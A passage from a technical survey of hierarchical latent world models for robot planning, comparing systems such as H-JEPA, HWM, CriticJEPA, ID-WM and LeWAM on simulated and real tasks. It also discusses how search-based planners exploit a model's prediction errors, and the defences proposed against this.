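One of Zhang and colleagues' tests supports the lack-of-data explanation, at least for the four-level model. When they planned with only that model's bottom level, they succeeded in 1.3% of trials. The top level's long steps play no part in such a plan, so the bottom level itself must have learned badly. In the three-level model, planning with the bottom level alone succeeded in 31% of trials, and adding the upper levels reduced this to 17%. Either explanation could account for that drop.

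The kind of data matters as well as the amount. For the ant maze, Zhang and colleagues had one set of recordings in which the robot changes direction at random every ten actions, and another in which it takes the shortest path to a goal four cells away. To train each level on different recordings, they trained level 1 first, froze it and then trained level 2. Success was 67% with random walks for level 1 and goal-directed walks for level 2, but 2% when the two sets were swapped. Training both levels together on both sets, with the same amount of computation, gave 54%.

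Level 1 seems to need data covering a wide range of leg movements, while level 2 needs data showing sustained locomotion. In this test, choosing the data for each level helped more than training the levels together.

### Separate spaces compared with a shared one

H-JEPA differs from a flat planner by planning at several time scales and measuring distances in more than one latent space. To separate the effects of these differences, Zhang and colleagues built a version of HWM with the same code, data and training settings as H-JEPA, but with upper levels that use level 1's latent states unchanged. This version therefore has a single latent space, like the original HWM in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*.

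With three levels in the ant maze, H-JEPA succeeded nearly twice as often as HWM. It had a smaller advantage on the cube task, and the two performed similarly in the four rooms and on Push-T. These differences only partly track how much detail the upper levels dropped. The wandering dot faded from the upper levels in the four rooms, yet separate spaces did not improve planning there. They did help on the cube task, where the upper levels had dropped very little.

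The next test kept planning flat and changed only the cost function. The planner used level 1's predictor, but it passed both the predicted state and the goal through the upper encoders before measuring the distance between them. With the three-level ant-maze model, the best of these costs gave 22% success, compared with 18% for the separate flat model and 73% for the full hierarchy. With the two-level model, the level-2 cost gave 31% and the hierarchy gave 39%.

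With three levels in the ant maze, the two changes help far more together than separately. The flat model succeeds 18% of the time, and a better cost alone adds about 4 percentage points. Using several time scales alone, as in HWM, raises success to roughly 40%, and combining the two changes raises it to 73%. The better cost probably helps the flat planner little because the planner still has to find a long series of torques, which makes even a good measure of distance to a far goal hard to use.

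The higher-level costs had a larger effect in the four rooms, where they raised the success of flat planning from 43% to 71% with the three-level model and from 9% to 39% with the two-level model. The second gain only brought the two-level model close to the 41% that the separate flat model reached with its ordinary latent distance. On the cube task, the level-2 cost lowered the two-level model's success from 24% to 13%, and on Push-T the choice of space made little difference.

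### Subgoals and steady progress

Planning at several time scales also changes the cost that the lower level must reduce. Zhang and colleagues used held-out expert recordings to measure how consistently each cost fell as the expert approached the goal. They report the rank correlation between time and falling cost, which is 1 if the cost drops at every step. For the subgoal columns, they cut each recording into short segments, used the level-2 latent state at the end of each segment as the subgoal, and ran level 1's predictor towards it with the recorded actions.

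| Environment | Level-1 distance to final goal | Level-2 distance to final goal, H-JEPA | Distance to subgoal, HWM | Distance to subgoal, H-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant maze | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Push-T | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Moving a cube | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Four rooms | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

A cost that rises along a good route steers the planner away from it, as the straight-line distance did with the ball behind the wall. Subgoals make such rises rare. In the ant maze, HWM gets the same improvement as H-JEPA, so the improvement comes from dividing the route rather than from using separate representation spaces. Some of it follows from the test's design, because each segment is short and ends at its own subgoal.

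A planning cost that falls steadily along an expert's route is also not enough for good planning. On the cube task, H-JEPA's level-2 distance to the final goal fell perfectly along such a route, but using the same kind of cost reduced the flat planner's success from 24% to 13%. The test includes only states on a good route, so it cannot show whether bad plans also get low costs.

### Plans for real robot videos

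On DROID, Zhang and colleagues again scored plans offline against the human operators' paths, without running them on a robot. They trained both levels with the action-recovery loss. The two-level H-JEPA followed the operators' paths more closely than the flat model and used less computation for planning. It also had a clear advantage over HWM. Level 2 had dropped little detail, so selective forgetting probably does not explain that advantage.

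Unlike in simulation, the planner here made one plan for a whole clip of about seven seconds and never observed the result. Level 2 planned 12 steps. Level 1 then planned all 36 of its own steps, using the whole series of level-2 predictions as subgoals, so level 2 guided level 1's search but did not shorten it.

The clips show people picking up and placing objects. The researchers chose clips with good lighting and large, clearly visible objects, and centred each one on the grasp so that a path straight to the final position would score badly. When they decoded the predicted latent states into images, the gripper moved down towards the object first, even in the clip with the lowest score.

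To check how reliable the score was, Zhang and colleagues computed it in two simulated tasks where they could also carry out the plans. In the drawer-closing task, higher scores correlated moderately with more progress. In the cube task, some flat and hierarchical planners had equal scores, but the hierarchical ones were much more successful at grasping. They therefore treat a higher score on DROID as evidence that one planner is better, but not of how much better. They name closed-loop control of a physical robot as the next test.

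## When the planner exploits the model's errors

Model exploitation occurs when a planner finds plans that look good only because the model mispredicts their outcomes. A plan can have a low predicted cost because it leads close to the goal or because the model is wrong about where it leads. The planner cannot distinguish these cases from the prediction alone, and a search through thousands of candidates is likely to find plans of both kinds.

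### Why a search finds mistakes

Call the cost of a plan's actual outcome its real cost, and the amount by which the model underestimates that cost its optimism. For a plan $a$ with optimism $\epsilon(a)$,

$$C_{\text{pred}}(a)=C_{\text{real}}(a)-\epsilon(a).$$

A search that lowers the predicted cost may be lowering the real cost or raising the optimism. Four candidates are enough to show the danger:

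| Plan | Real cost | Optimism | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 4 | -0.5 | 4.5 |
| D | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The planner picks D, the worst of the four in reality. If it had never sampled D, it would have picked A, the best.

Chance alone makes the lowest predicted cost too low. Suppose $N$ plans are equally good and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. According to Jia and colleagues, the model underestimates the cost of the plan that looks best by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$, which is $3.4\sigma$ for 300 candidates and $4.3\sigma$ for 9,000. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. The formula is only a rough guide for CEM, which draws later candidates near the best earlier ones.

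Gradient descent follows the slope of the predicted cost, which has the same two parts:

$$-\nabla C_{\text{pred}}(a)=-\nabla C_{\text{real}}(a)+\nabla\epsilon(a).$$

Suppose an action of size $x$ has a real cost of $1+(x-1)^2$, which the model underestimates by $x^2/2$. As gradient descent on the predicted cost moves $x$ from 0 to 1, the predicted cost falls from 2 to 0.5 and the real cost falls from 2 to 1. Gradient descent then continues to $x=2$, where the predicted cost is 0 but the real cost has risen back to 2.

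### Longer searches that lose good plans

The same reversal happens with CEM on image-based models. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ran one search per problem and executed the plan that CEM held after each round. On the Wall task with DINO-WM, success peaked at 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after the usual 30 rounds and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. For 122 of the problems, the plan from at least one round succeeded, but the plan after 30 rounds failed on 64 of those.

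Wall is an extreme case, partly because of a flaw in its training data. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both, and CEM exploited the mismatch by choosing actions that were too large. After Tian and colleagues trained the model further on corrected positions, the final plan solved 82% of problems and failed on only 5% of those that an earlier round had solved. Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost 14% to 68% of the problems they had solved earlier, and six lost at most 8%.

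This variation helps explain why Agrawal and colleagues found almost no gap between predicted and real distances with CEM. They measured the gap in PointMaze with DINO-WM, where Tian and colleagues found that CEM lost none of the 50 problems it had solved.

A larger search is often still worthwhile. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026), a single Push-T plan from JEPA-WM succeeded in 12.5% of trials with 320 candidates and 67.4% with 9,000. In PointMaze, most of the final candidates from the larger search were good, but the model's scores did not identify the best ones. The top-scoring candidate succeeded in 75.7% of trials, and a randomly chosen final candidate in 76.9%.

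On Metaworld, where Jia and colleagues attributed the failures to scoring, more search mainly made the predictions more optimistic. With DINO-WM, the known solution had a real cost of zero but a predicted cost of 0.58, higher than the 0.32 predicted for CEM's choices. Quadrupling the number of candidates lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks. Successes went from 45 to 43 with DINO-WM and from 27 to 34 with JEPA-WM, but either change could be due to chance.

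### Ninety gradient steps in the ant maze

In *CriticJEPA*, Liu and colleagues measured how optimism grows during a gradient search. They used a frozen three-level H-JEPA model in the ant maze and saved the simulator's full state at 720 moments when the planner had to replan. From each state, they executed the plans the search had reached after different numbers of steps, then compared the predicted and real distances to the current subgoal at most ten actions later.

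The first 10 gradient steps lowered the real error from 25.3 to 23.0. It was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90, so the last 60 steps did not help. The predicted error kept falling and ended at 6.7, so optimism, the real error minus the predicted error, nearly doubled from 8.6 to 16.7.

At 300 saved states, Liu and colleagues also executed eight plans of each of three kinds: optimised plans, each from a separate gradient search; recorded action sequences from the training data that began in similar states; and plans generated by a network trained to propose them for a given subgoal.

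| Plans | Rank correlation, predicted and real error | Model picks the best of eight | Real error of the model's pick | Mean optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | -0.03 | 12% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Generated | 0.28 | 22% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

The same predictor ranks recorded plans usefully but ranks optimised plans no better than chance. Choosing at random would pick the best of eight plans 12.5% of the time. Some of the drop may occur because eight plans that all minimise the same cost may differ little. Zhang and Li suggest this explanation for the poor ranking of CEM's final candidates. However, similarity does not explain why the predictor's optimism is nine times as high for optimised plans as for recorded ones.

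A planner needs candidate plans that head for the goal as well as a model that can rank them. The recorded plans had the highest correlation but gave the worst pick, because they matched only the starting state, not the subgoal.

The gradient search was also inconsistent. The three runs of one model solved 68%, 80% and 68% of the same 50 tasks, but 92% of the tasks were solved in at least one run. The frozen model can therefore support success on many tasks that a typical run fails, although a planner would have to know in advance which run will succeed to reach 92%. Average success stayed at 70% when the lowest level's search started from five times as many random plans. On tasks whose outcome varied between runs, the top level placed subgoals within 0.8 metres of a wall 14.3% of the time in failed runs and 7.1% of the time in successful ones.

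### Using the model only to choose

Liu and colleagues address this problem by having a learned generator propose the plans and using the world model only to choose among them. Each level of the hierarchy has its own generator, so the method covers macro-actions as well as basic actions.

The generator trains on the same recordings as the world model. Each training example is a stretch of recorded actions, with the state it ended in as the goal, so the recordings need no rewards. Let $x_1$ be the recorded actions, $x_0$ random noise of the same size, and $c$ the current state, the goal and the plan's length. A network $v$ learns the direction from the noise to the actions at points $x_\tau=(1-\tau)x_0+\tau x_1$ between them:

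$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\lVert v(x_\tau,\tau,c)-(x_1-x_0)\rVert^2.$$

To produce a plan, the generator starts from fresh noise and takes four steps in the directions that $v$ gives. Different noise leads to different plans. The planner draws 100 or 200 plans at each level, runs one rollout for each and chooses the plan with the lowest predicted cost.

A second version first improves every proposal with a few gradient steps. To keep the result close to the proposal $a_{\text{prop}}$, it minimises

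$$C_{\text{pred}}(a)+\frac{\lambda}{d}\lVert a-a_{\text{prop}}\rVert^2,$$

where $d$ is the number of values in the plan and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The final choice uses the predicted cost alone.

Each row of the table gives the average success over three separately trained world models. The last column shows how many times more computation H-JEPA's own search needs than the version with five gradient steps.

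| Environment | Levels | H-JEPA's gradient search | One proposal, no choice | Model chooses | Five steps, then model chooses | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant maze | 3 | 68% | 45% | 79% | 89% | 26× |
| Four rooms | 3 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 14× |
| Moving a cube | 2 | 49% | 100% | 100% | 92% | 44× |
| Moving a cube | 3 | 49% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50× |
| Push-T | 2 | 43% | 35% | 52% | 57% | 79× |
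| Push-T | 3 | 9% | 18% | 19% | 23% | 13× |

In the ant maze, H-JEPA's search takes about 131 trillion arithmetic operations per episode. The new planner takes 5.1 trillion with five gradient steps and 1.6 trillion without any. On 50 ant-maze tasks that the researchers generated after developing the method, success rose from 75% to 92%.

The evidence that the world model is useful for selecting proposals comes from the ant maze and two-level Push-T, where choosing among several proposals clearly beats taking one. In the four rooms and on the cube task, a single proposal already solved every problem, so the success there comes from the generator. Five gradient steps made the two-level cube planner worse, though that version also had fewer proposals to choose from.

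More refinement did not keep helping. On one ant-maze model with a fixed number of proposals, the success rate was 84.0% with no gradient steps, 94.7% with two and 90.7% with twenty. The drop from two to twenty steps is small for 150 episodes, but it fits the finding that real progress comes early in the search.

### Exploiting the upper level

Liu and colleagues cite an earlier case from hierarchical planning. In the two-level version of LeWorldModel that Caselli and colleagues built, the upper-level search could choose macro-actions unlike any in the recordings.

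To check for exploitation, Caselli and colleagues had the upper level predict two waypoints in a recording and measured the squared error at each. The second waypoint was CEM's target.

| Macro-actions | Input for the second prediction | Error at first waypoint | Error at second waypoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the recording | True latent state | 0.081 | 0.104 |
| From the recording | Model's own prediction | 0.081 | 0.216 |
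| Chosen by CEM | Model's own prediction | 0.347 | 0.011 |

The model predicts that CEM's plan will end closer to the target than the recorded actions that actually led there, with about a twentieth of the squared error. But the plan's first waypoint, which the lower level receives as its subgoal, is far from the recorded one. When the researchers turned CEM's subgoals into images, the images were blurry and did not match positions the agent could reach, which suggests that the plan was not just taking a different, equally good route.

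With regular replanning, the restricted search described earlier raised success from 39% to 49% for Push-T goals 50 actions away. But the restriction can exclude good plans. On the cube task with goals 75 actions away, it lowered success from 59% to 43% when the upper level planned two steps ahead.

Caselli and colleagues also tried restricting the search to a fixed vocabulary of learned macro-actions. With 128 entries, the best success rate at 75 actions rose from 20% to 34%, but with 16 entries it stayed at 20%. Zhao and colleagues instead shape the space of macro-actions during training, so that an unrestricted search is less likely to find meaningless ones.

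### Penalties for uncertainty

A common defence adds a penalty to plans about which the model is uncertain:

$$C_{\text{pred}}(a)+\beta\,U(a).$$

The uncertainty $U$ usually comes from an ensemble, a group of predictors trained from different random starts or on different samples of the data. They tend to disagree where training data is scarce. *Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) traces the idea of penalizing uncertainty to methods for learning policies from recorded data. MOReL ends a rollout with a penalty when it reaches unfamiliar states, and MOPO subtracts the uncertainty from the reward. Both work on physical measurements, while LOMPO applies the penalty in a latent space learned from images.

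*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) trained a policy for a four-legged robot inside a world model of physical measurements rather than images. Strengthening the penalty brought the imagined rewards closer to those in the simulator, but it also lowered the imagined rewards.

The evidence that ensembles help with image-based models is mixed. Tian and colleagues penalised disagreement among five predictors and raised success on Wall from 39% to 61%. Lu and colleagues averaged three models on Push-T and gained only 2.4 percentage points, while planning time tripled.

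Khan and Šiljak tested whether disagreement among three DINO-WM predictors tracks the real error in the predicted position of the Push-T block. The rank correlation was 0.56 one step ahead but only 0.22 by 15 steps, and planners need error estimates for long rollouts. With actions unlike those in the training data, the real error after ten steps was 2.6 times as large, but disagreement was only 1.2 times as large. This is a serious weakness because planners that exploit model errors often choose such actions.

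On a slippery floor, the prediction error nearly tripled, while disagreement among the three predictors fell by about a quarter. None of the three used the block's recent motion, so none could detect the change. The released model had much more training but did not use the block's motion either. The study did not test how a penalty based on disagreement affects planning success.

### Staying close to the training data

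Planners can also avoid unfamiliar plans directly. In one Push-T search reported in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026), CEM found a plan with a lower predicted cost than the expert's, but its largest action was 2.32 times the expert's largest. The paper's planner starts from a learned proposal, refines it with gradients and limits the size of the actions. It also adds a second cost that compares physical quantities estimated from the latent state with those of the goal. Average success over four tasks rose from 77.5% to 94.8%, but the comparison changes all these parts at once, so it doesn't separate their effects. The planner also needs the goal's physical measurements as well as its image.

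Even when each action is limited, the model can mispredict a sequence of ordinary actions. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (Jing and Boularias, 2025) therefore checks whether the predicted states resemble the training data. Jing and Boularias added this check to DINO-WM and report that the combined system needed less training data than earlier methods in simulated robot tasks.

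However, a predicted future can look familiar and still be wrong. Tian and colleagues tested several novelty scores on plans that had either kept or lost a solution. The scores separated the two groups barely better than chance, because the search had already pushed the predicted final state towards a realistic image of the goal.

They instead check each plan against the states the model predicts for it. From two successive predicted states, a small network estimates the total movement that the five actions between them must have produced. If the planned actions total 10 but the predicted states imply 5, the planner adds a penalty. The network trains in minutes and adds at most 3.1% to planning time. The table compares this check with other defences when the planner plans once, without replanning. All the models take images as input, and a dash means no reported result.

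| Defence | Wall | Moving a cube | Two rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 64% | 77% |
| Limit actions to the recorded range | 52% | 61% | 70% |
| Stop the search early | 56% | 68% | 77% |
| Penalise ensemble disagreement | 61% | – | – |
| Check actions against predicted states | 76% | 79% | 81% |
| Correct the training data | 82% | – | – |

Stopping early needs no extra computation and avoids the decline on Wall, but it cannot do better than the best round of the original search. Limiting the actions lowered success on two of the three tasks. The action check also lowered success when CEM was not exploiting the model, from 100% to 92% in PointMaze and from 67% to 52% on Push-T with JEPA-WM.

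Replanning reduces the need for any of these defences. The standard Wall test stops each search after 10 rounds and lets the agent replan, and the success rate was 88% without the check and 89% with it. On the cube task, the check raised success from 70% to 81% even with replanning.

When a model's predictions are very unreliable, a planner can do better without them. For each new Metaworld task, Jia and colleagues took the 30 recorded action sequences that best matched the robot's current and goal positions. Executing the average of these sequences solved 127 of 168 tasks, while using the model to choose one of them solved 84 with DINO-WM and 87 with JEPA-WM. Without the goal position of the robot's hand, averaging solved only 13 tasks. It also solved only 3 of 64 problems on Wall, where recorded routes pass through the door at different times.

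### Retraining on the planner's own plans

Correcting the model where the planner exploits it seems the most direct remedy, but the retraining experiments described earlier had mixed results. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, further training on the planner's own plans helped with block-pushing. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, it helped in only one of three environments and did not close the gap between predicted and real distances, though adversarial training did narrow that gap.

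Retraining also requires someone to carry out the planner's bad plans, which is harmless in a simulator but can damage a real robot.

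## Replacing search with learned generators and policies

Search can find plans for goals that don't appear in any recording, but each plan takes hundreds or thousands of rollouts. A trained network outputs an action or a subgoal almost at once, but is reliable only in situations that resemble its training data. Some planners combine the two. CriticJEPA, for example, generates candidate plans with its networks and selects among them with the world model. In a hierarchy, a network can replace the upper level's search for subgoals, the lower level's search for actions, or both.

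*Latent Geometry Beyond Search (2026)* removes the search for actions from an already trained world model. Its first attempt drew a straight line from the current latent state to the goal and used a network to infer the actions along that line. The network explained 99.3% of the variance in the actions between successive latent states, but the method planned poorly because the hard part is finding a valid route between distant states. The final method trains a network to output the next action directly from the current state, a distant goal and a limit on the remaining steps.

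### Searching among reachable subgoals

HWM's upper level searches over macro-actions, some of which lead to states the agent cannot reach. In ID-WM, Zhou and colleagues replace the macro-actions with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic samples. Given the current state, the model generates a state that the agent could reach within 25 actions. It trains on pairs of recorded states, without the actions between them.

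The same noise always produces the same subgoal, so the upper level can search over the noise. If $G$ is the generator, $s_0$ the current state and $n_k$ the noise for subgoal $k$, the planner computes $\hat s_k=G(\hat s_{k-1},n_k)$, starting from $\hat s_0=s_0$. It uses CEM to minimise

$$\lVert \hat s_5-s_g\rVert+\alpha\,R(n_1,\dots,n_5),$$

where $s_g$ is the goal. The penalty $R$ grows when any number in the noise goes above 2 or below -2. Only about 5% of draws from a standard normal distribution fall outside that range, so the generator has little training there, and a search could exploit its mistakes. Once the upper level has its five subgoals, a lower world model searches for the actions to reach each one in turn. For the ball behind the wall, two subgoals would cover the 31-action route.

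The main tests use positions and velocities from the simulator, not images. The table gives success rates for 50 pairs of starts and goals, averaged over three seeds. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy recorded actions towards a given goal. In the last Push-T row, training also used shifted and rotated copies of the recordings.

| Test | Behaviour cloning | HIQL | Flat planner | ID-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
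| Two rooms | 100% | 62% | 88% | 100% |
| Medium maze | 80% | 83% | 97% | 99% |
| Push-T, one fixed goal | 100% | 45% | 19% | 100% |
| Push-T, random goals | 21% | 2% | 21% | 77% |
| Push-T, random goals, added copies | 15% | 32% | 10% | 100% |
| Time to reach one goal | 73 s | 5.6 s | 17 s | 53 s |

The policy that copies actions always reaches the fixed goal but fails to reach most random ones, even with the added copies. ID-WM handles both kinds of goal, though its routes can be long. In the maze, its successful attempts took 164 actions on average, compared with 34 for HIQL. ID-WM's cost function measures only the distance between the last subgoal and the goal, so it does not penalise long routes.

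Dividing the work evenly between the levels was important. Success on random Push-T goals with the added copies was 6% with 25 subgoals spaced one block of five actions apart, but 96% with five subgoals spaced five blocks apart, which cover the same distance.

Zhou and colleagues also let the flat planner replan three times as often, to match ID-WM's running time. The flat planner's success rate on random goals rose only from 21% to 28%. They conclude that prediction errors, rather than too little search, limited its success. The test does not rule out too little search, because the planner searched more often but each search was no larger than before.

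Planning from images was much harder. ID-WM reached 90% of Push-T goals 25 actions away, 60% at 50 actions, 50% at 75 and 26% of random goals. In the same test, HWM did slightly better on the nearest goals but worse on all the others. Zhou and colleagues reimplemented this version of HWM because its code was not public.

### Predicting the next subgoal from demonstrations

FF-JEPA replaces the goal image and the upper-level search with a network that predicts the next state a demonstration would reach, given the current latent state and a written instruction. It then uses a world model to search for actions that lead to the predicted state. Masip and colleagues first train the world model on recordings of actions and their results, without task labels. They then train the prediction network on demonstrations of each task that don't include the actions.

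One version predicts a single subgoal, which averages over the demonstrations and may match none of them. A second version uses a diffusion model to sample several subgoals, plans towards each and carries out the plan with the lowest predicted cost.

The baseline is Diffusion Policy, which generates a sequence of actions from noise and trains on the same demonstrations with their actions included. Push-T scores are the share of the target area that the block covers. The other columns give success rates for ten kitchen tasks with a simulated arm and for finding objects in a building with a simulated four-legged robot.

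| Method | Push-T | Kitchen tasks | Building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 86% | 95% | 65% |
| FF-JEPA, single prediction | 82% | 89% | 82% |
| FF-JEPA, sampled subgoals | 76% | 83% | 91% |

These results are preliminary because they come from simulators and two random seeds, and the experiments did not test instructions absent from training. FF-JEPA also used thousands of recordings that Diffusion Policy did not, some of them from robots attempting the same tasks, but it needed no action labels for the demonstrations.

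Sampling helped in the building because the robot sometimes got stuck against a wall. The single-prediction network then kept producing the same subgoal, while the sampling network eventually produced one that freed the robot. Taking one sample per plan worked as well as taking four or eight, so the benefit came from drawing a new subgoal at each replan.

A subgoal network cannot make up for a poor latent space. On the kitchen tasks, FF-JEPA succeeded in 89% of trials with a world model trained on inverse dynamics, but in only 7% with one trained on SIGReg. The SIGReg model's latent states carried no usable information about objects beyond what the arm's position gave. On Push-T, the SIGReg model did better, reaching 82% coverage compared with 48% for the inverse dynamics model. Masip and colleagues could still pick the best model in advance by testing how well each reached goal images 25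 actions away.

### Managers and workers trained on rewards

Earlier hierarchies learned from rewards. *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) introduced Director, in which both levels are policies. Every eight steps, the upper policy, or manager, picks one of about 17 million codes, and a decoder turns the code into a latent state of 1,024 numbers. The lower policy, or worker, receives this state as its goal and earns a reward for getting close to it. The manager earns the task's reward plus a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

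Director trains both policies on imagined rollouts, so it does not search when it acts. Controlling a simulated four-legged robot with a first-person camera, it solved four mazes, while the flat Dreamer agent solved only the smallest. However, *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning (2024)* points out that Director has two levels of policy but only one world model, which predicts a single step at a time.

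THICK, published by Christian Gumbsch and colleagues in 2024, has two levels of prediction. Part of the lower level's latent state changes only occasionally, and the upper level predicts the situation in which that part will next change. The upper level's steps therefore vary in length, and the situations it predicts can serve as subgoals for the lower level.

Puppeteer, the system in *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers (2024)*, controls a simulated humanoid with 56 controllable joints. The upper level uses camera images to choose target positions for the head, hands and feet, and the lower level finds joint movements that follow them. Each level is a TD-MPC2 agent that searches with help from a policy. The lower level trains once on 836 motion-capture clips and is then reused for every task. Both levels act at the same rate, so they differ in how finely they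 control the body rather than in time scale. Puppeteer earned about as much reward as a single TD-MPC2 agent, but 46 people who compared the two generally preferred Puppeteer's movements.

More recent work tries to keep managers from choosing subgoals that workers cannot reach. In text environments, *SCOPE (2025)* builds the manager's world model by running the trained worker inside the worker's own world model. It can then check whether the worker reaches a proposed subgoal within a set number of steps. *S3 (2026)* instead restricts subgoals according to the uncertainty of a coarse model of the environment.

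*Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model (2026)* trains one policy inside an abstract world model and uses that policy to guide a second policy's exploration in the real environment. The second policy can learn to act well even if the world model is inaccurate.

### One model that predicts and acts

Models that predict both future observations and actions are called world action models, whether or not they plan. According to *LeapBot-WA (2026)*, most learn to generate video, which some use for planning and others skip at run time to save computation.

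Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026), in *LeWAM*, train an encoder, a predictor and a policy together, with about 17 million parameters in all. The loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{prediction}}+\mathcal L_{\text{action}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}.$$

LeWAM's action term trains the policy to turn noise into recorded actions, much as CriticJEPA's generators do. CriticJEPA adds its generators to a frozen world model, while LeWAM's action term also changes the encoder, so the latent states tend to keep information that matters for control.

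LeWAM builds each candidate plan by sampling actions from its policy, predicting the state after the first five actions, and repeating from that state until it reaches the horizon. It improves each candidate with a few gradient steps and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. A penalty keeps the result close to what the policy proposed.

On contact-rich tasks, average success rose from 28.6% with LeWorldModel and CEM to 89.7% with LeWAM. For goals 100 actions away, average success over four tasks rose from 10.9% to 46.2%. The table shows how much success varied among these four tasks. The third task involves a cube, a drawer, a window and buttons, and the fourth is a puzzle with nine buttons.

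| Task | LeWorldModel, 25 actions | LeWAM, 25 actions | LeWorldModel, 100 actions | LeWAM, 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 69% | 95% | 3% | 43% |
| Moving a cube | 100% | 100% | 4% | 82% |
| Several objects | 45% | 83% | 36% | 56% |
| Button puzzle | 10% | 74% | 1% | 3% |

The Push-T gain may be smaller than it looks. At 50 actions, the flat LeWorldModel planner reached 12% of goals in Fu and colleagues' test but 53% in Caselli and colleagues'. However, Fu and colleagues started every trial from the first frame of a recording, which may be harder. LeWAM's policy also receives the number of steps remaining to the goal, so the result depends on knowing roughly how far away the goal is.

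Fu and colleagues also found a flaw in the usual cube test, which checks only the cube's position. For goals 25 actions away, a robot that never moved passed 43% of the time, because the cube was often already close to its target. They added a check on the gripper's position, which cut this to 3%. So high success rates on nearby cube goals under the old test are weak evidence of good planning.

Adding planning to LeWAM's policy still raised success on Push-T by 14.7 percentage points over executing the policy's actions directly. Without SIGReg, the gain was only 2.7 points, so the quality of the latent space affects the planner more than the policy.

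Researchers at Nvidia gave the name LeWAM to a different model. In *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026) report that its policy matches an ordinary one of the same size. When their planner searched over raw actions, it exploited errors in the predictions. Searching over the policy's input noise worked better because most candidates stay close to realistic behaviour, which is much the same reason that ID-WM searches over noise.

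*Joint World Action Models through Differentiable Trajectory Optimization (2026)* trains the generator using a frozen world model, so the training cannot alter the world model's predictions.

### Time per decision

The times below come from different graphics cards and tasks, so only large differences are meaningful. The two simulated systems ran on the same type of card.

| System | How it chooses actions | Time | Tested on |
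|---|---|---|---|
| LeWAM | Policy proposals and five gradient steps | 0.02 s per plan | Simulator |
| LeWorldModel | CEM with 9,000 candidates | 0.4–0.8 s per plan | Simulator |
| S-JEPA | Search with a likelihood cost | 1.2 s per plan | Real arm |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | CEM with 8,000 candidates, one step ahead | 16 s per action | Real arm |
| Cosmos | Search over generated videos | 4 minutes per action | Real arm |

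LeWAM made 52.5 plans per second on average over four tasks, 32 times as many as LeWorldModel. Whether the speedup matters depends on how quickly the robot needs each plan. The cube recordings have 20 actions per second, so a planner that replans every five actions has 0.25 seconds for each plan. LeWorldModel's search takes 0.77 seconds on that task, and LeWAM takes 0.02.

Policies can be slower than planners. In the ID-WM tests, behaviour cloning took longer than ID-WM to reach a goal because it generates actions through many denoising steps. By contrast, FF-JEPA takes two to five times as long per step as Diffusion Policy, though it is faster than HWM and the flat planner. *Neuro Inspired Robotics (2026)* attributes the delay in world action models to predicting the future before acting, not to model size.

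### Planners and policies on real robots

Many of the most widely publicised robot systems are vision-language-action models, which are policies. Google DeepMind released one, Gemini Robotics 2.5, in November 2026, and Parada (2026) calls it the company's most capable model of this kind. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* describes that model's predecessor as converting vision and language into motor control. A smaller version takes text, images and readings from the robot's body and outputs actions as numbers (Google DeepMind, 2026).

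These robots can still have two levels. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a separate model that plans multi-step tasks and leaves the movements to a vision-language-action model. In the 2025 generation, the upper model gave the lower one a natural-language instruction for each step (Google DeepMind, 2025). These instructions serve the same purpose as latent subgoals in HWM.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that Google tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 on more than 200 real tasks. Success was 30% to 100% higher than an earlier baseline, depending on task type, and the robots finished 20% to 30% faster. On working Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets from bins and sorted them into containers with 96% success. Another model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. Google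 did not disclose the number of trials or how long they took.

That 96% cannot be compared with S-JEPA's 85% or HWM's 70% on real arms, because the robots, tasks and training data all differ, and the factory trial involved one kind of job in a known place. The trial shows that a policy can be reliable at a repeated task, but not how a planner would have performed there.

Fu and colleagues ran a more controlled robot test, but LeWAM used only its policy, without planning. They trained all the methods on the same demonstrations and gave each 30 attempts per task. The last column gives the number of arithmetic operations, in billions, for one sequence of actions. π0.5 is a vision-language-action model.

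| Policy | Pick and place | Push-T | Stack tape | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 19 | 16 | 0 | 270 |
| π0.5 | 14 | 3 | 9 | 3,604 |
| LeWAM | 16 | 8 | 6 | 270 |
| LeWAM with a frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder | 15 | 12 | 5 | 270 |

Training a policy together with a world model did not clearly help or hurt its performance on a real robot. The policies' totals ranged from 26 to 35 successes in 90 attempts, a spread that could be due to chance, and no policy was best at everything.

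HWM's comparison with the π models is still the closest to a direct test of planning against robot policies, but the systems used different cameras, training data and kinds of goal.

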